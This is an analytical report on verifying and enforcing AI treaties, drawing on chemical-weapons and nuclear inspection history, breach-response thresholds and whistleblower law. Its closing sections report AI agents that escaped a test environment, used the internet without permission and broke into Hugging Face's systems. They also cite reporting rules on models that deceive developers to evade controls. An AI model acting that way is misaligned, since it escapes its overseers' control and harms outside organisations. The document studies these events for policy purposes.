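The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger procedure than anything Kennedy asked for. Under a *challenge inspection*, any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any site in another member state, and the accused government can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority.

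The host state can use *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. It can cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it withholds full access, it must make a reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. According to War on the Rocks, inspectors sometimes use "blinding software", which reports only whether a given chemical is present.

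No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet in the Convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it, and in 2018 the United States bombed Syrian sites that it linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) asks why the United States didn't first request an inspection of those sites.

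Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests two reasons why states were reluctant to challenge Syria formally. They seem to have feared the political risk, and a badly conducted inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. Trapp, who helped negotiate the Convention and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, also describes a habit of treating many breaches as administrative problems and offering help.

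The possibility of a veto doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In 2013 the Executive Council gave member states a special power to name suspect sites in Syria for inspections that the Council could not block. States never used that power either. They preferred missions that the Syrian government had agreed to, although this left investigators dependent on what Syria would support.

Coe and Vaynman's theory is about the fears of the state under inspection, so it explains managed access better than the absence of requests. The accuser also worries that inspectors might arrive too late and find nothing, which would help a guilty government, and that the accused might demand an inspection in return. States still tend to choose milder steps. In March 2026, for example, France took part in a joint request for clarification under the Convention, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale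 No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

After so long without a request, some practical arrangements are incomplete. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states hadn't told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 hadn't given it any information about radio frequencies for inspection teams.

AI inspections would need a shorter deadline for access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host state has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. That may be too short to remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory, but it is long enough to delete files and switch the chips to permitted work.

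### What a data centre visit could expose

A data centre may hold several kinds of secret in one building:

| What inspectors could learn | Why the host would worry |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system | Anyone with a copy can run the system |
| Training code and methods | A rival could build better systems with the chips it already has |
| Customers' data | Companies could lose business, and spies could gain useful information |
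| Military and intelligence work | A rival could see what the armed forces use AI for |
| The building's power, cooling and security | This would help someone planning sabotage or an air strike |

The trade-off between verification and security is worse for model weights than it was for missiles, because weights are easier to steal. A Soviet inspector could not leave with an American missile, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A corrupt inspector who copied the weights could give a rival the capability that the agreement was meant to restrict.

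Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That might make American data centres easier to open than Chinese ones, but their contents would be just as valuable. The same company may serve hospitals and the armed forces from one site. Moving military work to separate buildings would help, but inspectors wouldn't know what was happening inside them.

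### Better analysis and yes-or-no proofs

Better technology lets inspectors learn more from less access, but Daley argues that it also makes inspection harder for states to accept. The example is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts. A joint body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. With better AI tools, its analysts would be more likely to spot an undeclared run, but they could also infer more about everything else in the records.

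A host state that shares a log of a data centre's power use can't know how much it is giving away, because its rival can keep the log and analyse it again with better software. Today the log might show roughly how hard the chips are working. Later software might also reveal how large the model is, or when its training will finish. If the host responds by supplying less detailed logs, the rival is again unsure whether the host is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state can use that doubt to demand more access.

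Daley's argument gives no reason to expect that the harm will always outweigh the benefit. Satellites helped make some Cold War agreements possible by letting each side check the other's missile silos without entering its territory. Better analysis of satellite photos could do the same for data centres. The danger is greater with records that the host supplies.

Some engineers would rather keep the raw records inside the building. A chip could sign a statement of how much computation it had done, and a sealed computer could add up the statements and report only whether the total was under the limit. This would be much like the missile sensor of 1987.

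Both sides would have to trust the device. The host would worry that it was secretly sending out data, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have examined, but list several unsolved problems. Verifiers would need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and tests to catch code written to fool the checks. Researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of the parts. A proof that reveals nothing but compliance is a reasonable research goal, but a treaty signed today couldn't rely on one.

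### The dispute over tracked chips

A dispute over AI chips that began in 2025 gives some idea of how governments react to monitoring hardware. In May of that year, US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which aimed to catch smugglers by requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking.

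Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches" (ways to turn them off remotely) and argued that adding them would help hackers. The August Reuters report on hidden trackers is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials, although the trackers were separate devices, not part of the chips. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December, Nvidia described optional software that could show data-centre operators where their chips were, and said it couldn't use the software to switch the chips off.

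The argument continued in 2026. Even the remote checks that CSET favours would need follow-up physical inspections, so states would still have to admit inspectors.

China's reaction is weak evidence about how it would treat a treaty. The American proposals would monitor chips in other countries to enforce rules that the United States made alone, and China would get nothing in return. Its government also wants companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives it another reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's. A treaty could offer China the same information about American chips. But the United States would then have to allow its own data centres to contain monitoring devices that Chinese engineers had helped design, and it already keeps Huawei equipment out of its telephone networks on security grounds.

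## What should follow when a breach is suspected or found?

When a regulator discovers that a city has been scoring its residents, the scores have usually already harmed people, so the main aims are to end the practice and remedy the harm. When inspectors find a secret training run above the permitted level, the aim is to stop it before it produces the banned system, so authorities may have to act faster and on weaker evidence than a court normally would.

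### Acting in time

A late response to social scoring is still useful, but a late response to a banned training run may achieve very little. If a court takes three years to rule on social scoring, a family placed in the wrong flat because of its score will have spent three years there, but the city can still delete the scores and offer the family a better flat. A training run produces a file that people can copy and hide, and if the finished system can escape human control, finding the file may not be enough.

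A capability prohibition therefore works only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time to finish the system

Suppose a secret project takes three months, and inspectors check at the end of each month, with a 50% chance of noticing it each time. They have an 87.5% chance of finding the project over the three checks. But if governments need a month to agree on a response and carry it out, the last check comes too late, and the chance of finding the project in time to respond is 75%. If they need two months, the chance is 50%, so quicker decisions can help as much as better sensors.

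The IAEA plans nuclear inspections on similar reasoning. It aims to detect the loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn either into a bomb. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing first, the goal is a year.

AI chips might allow much less time. The developer with 16,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. Scher and colleagues would give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, so the run could pass the limit before the explanation was due. That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because the limit is deliberately low. A dangerous system would probably take longer to train, but nobody knows how much longer.

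Scher and colleagues could have designed their plan to give a longer *breakout time*, the time between the start of an attempt to build the banned system and its success. If states destroyed the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for an attempt to succeed. Scher and colleagues decided to keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI and because they think monitoring can work, so their plan depends much more on fast detection than a plan without chips would.

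### How much evidence is enough?

Waiting for certainty can mean waiting too long, but acting on every suspicion would punish a lot of innocent people. Decision theory offers a simple way to compare the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a breach is real, L_miss the loss from ignoring a real breach, and L_false the loss from acting against someone who has kept the rule. Doing nothing costs p × L_miss on average, and acting costs (1 − p) × L_false. Acting is the better choice when:

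p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

Suppose 1% of 1,000 data centres are secretly breaking the rule. A monitoring system raises an alarm at 90% of the violating sites and, by mistake, at 5% of the compliant ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Keeping the rule | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 15% chance of a breach. The figure is low because there are 99 innocent sites for every guilty one. If missing a breach is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and it makes sense to act on the alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and it doesn't make sense to act.

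The formula gives an awkward answer when the possible loss is enormous. If a missed breach were 1,000 times as harmful as a false accusation, the threshold would be about 0.1%. That is lower than the 1% chance that applied before any alarm, so governments would have a reason to act against every data centre without evidence. This is a fairly good argument for monitoring all data centres, but it does not come close to justifying bombing them.

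The way out is to notice that the cost of a false accusation depends on what the accuser does about it. Here are some invented figures, with the loss from a missed breach set at 100:

| Response | Loss if the suspicion is wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 1% |
| Inspect the site | 5 | 5% |
| Pause the work for a month | 25 | 20% |
| Bomb the site | 900 | 90% |

(The table assumes that each response would prevent the whole loss, which is generous to the letter asking for an explanation.)

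A 15% probability of a breach is enough to justify an inspection here, but not a pause. If the inspection is as accurate as the first check and its errors are independent, a second positive result raises the probability to about 77%, which is enough to justify pausing the work but not an air strike. A negative result lowers it to about 2%.

Governments will disagree about the losses even when they agree about the evidence. The accuser worries about missing a breach, while the accused is harmed by a false alarm. A government that doesn't believe loss of control is a real risk will also set L_miss much lower, so it will want more proof before supporting a response.

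### Why courts need more proof, and when they can act sooner

A court couldn't use a 10% threshold for punishment. If it punished everyone with a 15% chance of guilt, about 85 out of every 100 people it punished would be innocent. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes punishing an innocent person ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Most civil courts require only that a claim be more likely than not to be true, which is roughly the 50% threshold that applies when both errors are equally bad.

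A more serious crime doesn't reduce the defendant's right to a fair trial. Courts don't convict people of murder on less evidence than they need for shoplifting, although failing to catch a murderer is much worse. Punishment also usually comes after the harm, so convicting an innocent person doesn't prevent that harm.

Judges can still act on weaker evidence by ordering *interim measures*, temporary orders that apply until the court decides the case and don't imply that the defendant is guilty. Judges generally consider whether there is a serious case to answer, whether waiting could cause irreversible harm, and how much the order would hurt the other side. The European Court of Human Rights mostly uses them to stop governments from deporting people to places where they might face torture or death.

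In the scoring city case, a judge could stop officials from giving the family's flat to somebody else until the trial. For a suspected training run, a judge could order the company to pause training and keep its records. An innocent company might lose only a few weeks, but that could be a serious setback in a race with other developers. English courts usually deal with this risk by making the claimant promise to pay for the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. A capability treaty could include a similar promise, which might also discourage states from using false accusations to slow a rival.

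The MIRI draft reduces the burden of proof in another way. Scher and colleagues would have members assume that any unauthorised AI development above the draft's limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove the excess computing but not what anyone intended to build. They also think countries may need severe penalties for people who carry out forbidden research. The assumption is reasonable grounds for stopping a training run, but it would be much harder to defend as grounds for a long prison sentence.

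### What happens after a European Court judgment

Human rights bodies often clearly establish a breach and then spend years trying to get the government to remedy it. After the European Court of Human Rights rules against a government, it must pay any damages and put things right for the applicant as far as it can, for example by reopening an unfair trial. If a bad law caused the violation, the government is supposed to change it too. The government sends a plan to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member states, and the Committee keeps the case open until it is satisfied.

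This would suit a ban on social scoring quite well. The Committee could ask whether other cities were still using scores, as well as whether one family had got its flat back. But it can't do much about a government that refuses. It can ask the Court, by a two-thirds vote, to rule that the government has failed to carry out the judgment. It did so with Azerbaijan in 2017 over the imprisonment of the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov, and with Turkey in 2022 over the imprisonment of the philanthropist Osman Kavala. Azerbaijan released Mammadov in 2018, before the Court had ruled, but Turkey kept Kavala in prison even after the Court ruled against it a second time.

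The Council of Europe can also expel a member, but that takes the Court's protection away from the people who may need it most.

### Iran and Syria

Weapons treaties usually provide for increasingly severe responses. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) describes these as a "ladder". States start with consultations and fact-finding, and may go on to sanctions or the loss of privileges. Serious cases can go to the UN Security Council. Each step needs political support, and the process can stall at any of them.

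The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, though the Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the 2025 vote, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. In June 2026 the board demanded access and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium but did not send the case to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026).

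The board finally took that step on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and each has a veto. A similar report in 2006 did lead the Council to order Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and then to impose sanctions when Iran didn't. A 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions, but they returned in 2025.

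Iran's case is a warning about using force to stop a suspected project. The bombing may have delayed Iran's nuclear work, but the IAEA says it can no longer verify the state of the sites it can't visit or the material there. Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that the attacks made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". A government with something to hide would have reason to say this, but damaged nuclear sites can be dangerous. Bombing a data centre could similarly destroy the chips and end inspectors' access, while leaving other states unsure whether anyone had copied the model first.

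The response to Syria's use of chemical weapons was slow and much milder. In April 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to suspend Syria's rights over attacks in 2017 and its failure to declare all its weapons. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Syria lost its vote in the annual conference and on the OPCW's Executive Council. It was the first member state to be punished this way, according to Newsday (2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". States may have been able to agree on it partly because nobody has a veto in the conference.

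Syria was supposed to regain its rights only after the OPCW's head reported that it had completed every step the Executive Council had demanded. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor began to cooperate. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) records that in November 2025 the members relaxed the condition, letting the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026).

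The suspension doesn't seem to have changed Assad's behavior, since cooperation improved only after his government fell. It may have been more useful afterwards, because it gave the new government something to gain by revealing hidden weapons. A sanction like this could help bring a country back into a treaty on surveillance after a change of government, but it would be useless against an AI project that needed only a few months to finish.

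### The penalties in the superintelligence draft

Scher and colleagues propose a much faster and more forceful set of responses:

| Response | Who can start it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Any member state | The accused has five days to explain itself |
| Short-notice inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours, and no more than 20 inspections a year in one country |
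| Extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware or a call for sanctions | The Executive Council | It has found a breach |
| "Protective Actions" | Any member state | "Credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence |

Protective Actions could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre, even in a country that never joined the agreement. Except in an emergency, they are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions and visa bans. The attacker would have to explain publicly what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the operation to take territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards and could penalise a state that acted without good reason.

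A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They want other states to be able to act against a country that tries the same thing with AI.

The system is weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Because the Executive Council works by consensus, either could block a finding against itself or a critical review of its own Protective Action. The other would be left with diplomacy, its own sanctions, and sabotage or military force against a nuclear power. The draft also doesn't say how probable a breach must be before evidence is "credible", so a government that feared human extinction might accept a very low probability.

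The draft's legal basis is also open to challenge, because it relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one. Dunworth points out that a treaty's enforcement rules must comply with the general prohibition on force. Members can't remove the protection this prohibition gives to countries that never agreed to the treaty.

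Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself as it thinks necessary, so it's better to state the consequences clearly and set some limits. They have a point, since a government that knows the consequences is less likely to miscalculate. But a threat deters only if it is believable, and China might doubt that the United States would really bomb a Chinese data centre, or vice versa.

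They also mention less violent options. Each country could install a "kill switch" that let the other permanently shut off its chips, or chips could need a licence that several countries had to keep renewing. The licence looks better by the reasoning above, because a country could withhold it on moderate evidence and renew it if the suspicion was wrong, whereas a permanent shutdown would need much stronger proof. Both would require the sort of control over chips that China's government has objected to.

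### Managing breaches or punishing them

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that treaties don't need heavy penalties because governments usually try to keep their agreements and rarely violate them deliberately. Violations often happen because the treaty is unclear, or because a government lacks the money or skill to do what it promised or needs time to change its economy or laws. Sanctions do little to fix these problems, and they are expensive and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes would rather settle what the rules mean, help struggling governments, and accept some violations as long as overall compliance is good enough for the treaty's purpose.

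Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states comply so well because they mostly sign easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after budget cuts but still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it, and expect deep treaties to need stronger punishment.

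Their model of a trade agreement shows why. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs. As they agree to larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough punishment to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to end cooperation forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. A country that cheats has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it did to others. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point is convincing.

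The historical evidence is less clear. Downs and his co-authors cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which demanded a lot and led to many violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics made it reluctant to respond to the ones it knew about. But the missile and arms reduction treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and his co-authors suggest that these cuts were less demanding than they look, because the Soviet political system was changing anyway. They may be right, but this explanation makes their theory harder to test. Dai notes that they also found that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some US-Soviet agreements that had no formal penalties.

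An example from Chayes and Chayes suggests that states should react to small breaches too. A 1972 treaty on missile defences required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States didn't react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged this. Promptly asking about the earlier radars might have been enough, and would have taken very little effort.

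The management approach fits many breaches of use bans. A city might honestly believe that its fraud check isn't social scoring, and a poor country may not have a regulator who understands the software. Clearer rules and training would help both, but they would make little difference to a company whose business is selling banned surveillance software. Fines like those in the EU AI Act are more useful against such a company.

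They wouldn't stop a government that deliberately watches its opponents either. A surveillance ban is a deep treaty for such a government, though it requires very little of a country that never planned this kind of surveillance. Downs's theory suggests that a government that wants to watch its opponents needs a strong threat of punishment to comply, but other states rarely have a reason to provide one, and retaliating in kind would only hurt their own citizens. Domestic courts and voters are probably a better hope, unless the government already controls them.

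A capability prohibition fits the enforcement theory much better. Developers are spending enormous sums to build more capable systems, so halting would be a very deep commitment. No level of violations is acceptable, either, if one secret project could cause a catastrophe. A ban on social scoring would be a great success if 99 countries out of 100 complied, but the same compliance with a ban on superintelligence might not prevent a catastrophe. Inspectors would still need the management approach for everyday problems such as lost serial numbers and late reports. If they treated every clerical error as an attempt to build superintelligence, companies would start hiding their mistakes.

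Even the enforcement theory has a gap here, because its punishments come after the cheating and assume that punishment will still be possible. A state that secretly built a decisive weapon might be too powerful to punish, and if it lost control of the system, there might be nobody left to punish it. A government that expected to win quickly would have little reason to fear sanctions next year. It would have more reason to hesitate if it expected inspectors to find the project and other states to shut it down before it was finished.

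## Could the tools of one system find breaches of the other's rules?

A worldwide register of AI chips would do little to help states detect mass surveillance, because surveillance needs little compute. Complaints would also do little to expose a secret training run, since nobody outside the project has anything to complain about until the finished system does harm.

### The compute needed to watch a country

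Suppose a government wants to recognise faces in a country of 100 million people, and its cameras catch each person 100 times a day. Software turns each picture of a face into a short list of numbers and compares it with the lists for people the police are looking for. If that takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per face, a day's work comes to:

100 million people × 100 pictures × 10¹⁰ FLOP = 10²⁰ FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of capacity, as in the earlier training example, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so three could do the job.

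Reading people's messages takes more computation. A language model does roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. If the model has 10 billion weights and reads 10,000 tokens per person per day, the total is about 2 × 10²² FLOP a day, or the work of some 600 chips. Ten thousand tokens is around 7,500 English words, which is more than most people write in a day.

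Here are the same estimates with some more expensive versions:

| Task, for 100 million people | FLOP per day | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 10 billion faces with a short list of suspects | 10²⁰ | 3 |
| Compare them with every resident | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 30 |
| Find the faces in video from a million cameras | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 125 |
| Read 10,000 tokens per person with a small language model | 2 × 10²² | 600 |
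| Read 100,000 tokens per person with a model ten times larger | 2 × 10²⁴ | 58,000 |

10¹⁰ FLOP per face is within the range of published models. MobileFaceNet, a network for phones, needs less than a billion operations per face, and the 100-layer network that engineers often use with the ArcFace method needs about 24 billion. The chip count in the first row could therefore be anywhere from one to seven. The second row assumes the computer checks every resident's entry each time, though real systems have shortcuts.

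Finding faces in raw video takes more computation than recognising them, because software has to search every frame, including those without faces. The table assumes five frames a second and 10¹⁰ FLOP per frame, a realistic figure for small pictures. High-definition video could take several times as much. But some cameras find faces with cheap built-in processors, which a register of AI chips would leave out. All the figures assume that the chips are equally busy day and night, so a government that wanted instant results at rush hour would need more chips.

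Even if these estimates are ten times too low, counting chips is a poor way to find this kind of surveillance. Three chips are well under the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft, and older graphics cards could do the same work. The draft would require six hundred chips to be in a declared facility, but that is only about 0.004% of the world's stock in early 2026, and intelligence services might miss them if the government hid them. The government wouldn't need a large training run either, because it could download suitable models.

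Only the last row describes something hard to hide. Satellites could probably spot a site with 58,000 chips, but from above it would look like any other data centre, and the owner could say it was running a chatbot.

### Same chips, different list of faces

Inspectors inside the building would have a similar problem. They might establish that the chips were running a face-recognition model, but a lawful search and a banned one can use the same model and the same amount of compute. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the list of faces and the legal authority for the search.

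The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists "application-specific verification" among the things a verification system could check, such as whether an AI model is being used in healthcare, finance or the military. That might narrow a search, but knowing that an AI system belongs to the police doesn't show what they are doing with it. The Board also notes that power meters and network monitors added to existing chips can't show what a computation is about. Future chips might make it possible to prove almost any property of a computation without revealing the rest. The police could then prove that their computer had searched only for faces on lists signed by a judge, though someone would still have to check that the judge was independent and the lists were lawful.

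Compute accounting may be more useful once investigators suspect somebody. If a city denies having a scoring system, a register might show that it owns unexplained servers. The Board describes a plan in which cloud companies, before renting a developer a lot of compute, would check that it had notified the authorities. Similar records could help a regulator identify a surveillance firm's customers. But most surveillance jobs are too small to trigger such a check, so the regulator would need to know which company to ask about.

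### Employees in place of victims

The people who work on a forbidden training run could report it to a regulator. Engineers know roughly how large a run is, and safety staff may know what the model can do. A report from one of them would alert the regulator to a breach, much as a victim's complaint does.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Most of its requirements took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains.

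Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The rules leave out many people who might notice a secret training run, such as a data-centre electrician or an engineer who schedules jobs on the chips. Those people have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a very large run isn't illegal in California.

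The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. A police technician who reports an illegal face search could therefore use the same law as an engineer who reports a dangerous model. But the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information, so it offers little protection to someone inside an intelligence agency. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025 proposed federal protection for AI workers, including contractors.

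These laws protect people from their employers, so they help much less if the government itself runs the secret project. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Soviet scientists had developed the nerve agents now known as Novichok. Russia arrested him for disclosing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994 after an international campaign. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't add these agents to its lists until 2019, the year after the poisonings in Salisbury, England. Independent courts don't always protect whistleblowers either. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he told a British newspaper about its nuclear weapons.

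Repression can greatly reduce the chance that someone reports a forbidden run. Suppose 200 people know about the run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report falls to about 18%. It is also about 18% if only 20 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting. A government can therefore use fear or a smaller team to help keep the secret, and AI systems that do more of the engineering would make a small team more practical.

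A treaty could let employees report directly to an international body and offer asylum to them and their families. That would make insiders more likely to report breaches, but it might also attract people with invented stories, so a report would be a good reason to inspect a site but not to bomb it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories.

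Whistleblowers may do more to uncover secret surveillance than any other tool discussed here, because they can explain what a list of faces is for. But whistleblowing is dangerous in repressive states, and those are the states whose surveillance people most want to expose.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. No treaty banned these models, but the incident is useful for studying how outsiders learn about a dangerous capability inside a company.

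Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, so in Dai's terms it could detect the harm but not its source.

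OpenAI supplied the missing information. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, made the connection to the Hugging Face incident the next day, and went public on 21 July. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never released.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what the earlier warning signs meant. This is a problem for any system that relies on whistleblowers, because people can't report a danger they don't recognise.

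### What the regulators learned

The authorities learned much of what they know from OpenAI's own publications. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But an official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

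California, New York and Illinois define an incident using the same four categories, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the categories require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often can't know whether these conditions hold until it has the report. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been harmed, and would cover models that companies use only internally.

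When a deadline starts also matters. Fifteen days from OpenAI's alert of 19 July would have been 3 August, long after the company had publicly disclosed the incident. Fifteen days from the alert of 27 June would have been 12 July, four days before Hugging Face's announcement, though the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems by then.

OpenAI reported the break-in directly to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required this but may not cover future incidents. One gap, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, is that the duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market. Outside researchers discovered the wiki hijacking, a separate incident, before OpenAI or the AI Office did. OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident,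 known as RubyGems, when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") appeared, although the AI Office knew about it. The law requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but is vague about what counts as serious.

The AI Office handles the Commission's new powers to inspect advanced models. Its evaluation unit had only 36 people just before those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Euronews reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

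OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study what its models had done. Mission Local reports that they had access to only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their report could help people understand the models, but a regulator couldn't rely on it to judge the company's conduct.

American states tried ordinary legal powers instead. Fifteen demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI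 for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and points to its technical report and the independent one.

If a treaty had banned the unreleased model, the break-in would have helped to expose it. A victim's complaint can therefore reveal a forbidden capability, but here it did so only after the model had attacked someone who noticed, and the developer then came forward. A government with a secret military project would have much less reason to admit responsibility.

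### Incident reports for banned uses

Incident reports can cover harmful uses too. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes one duty to report incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models and a similar, separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that searches recorded footage for faces. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes breaking EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company might have to report that its software had led the police to arrest the wrong person. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

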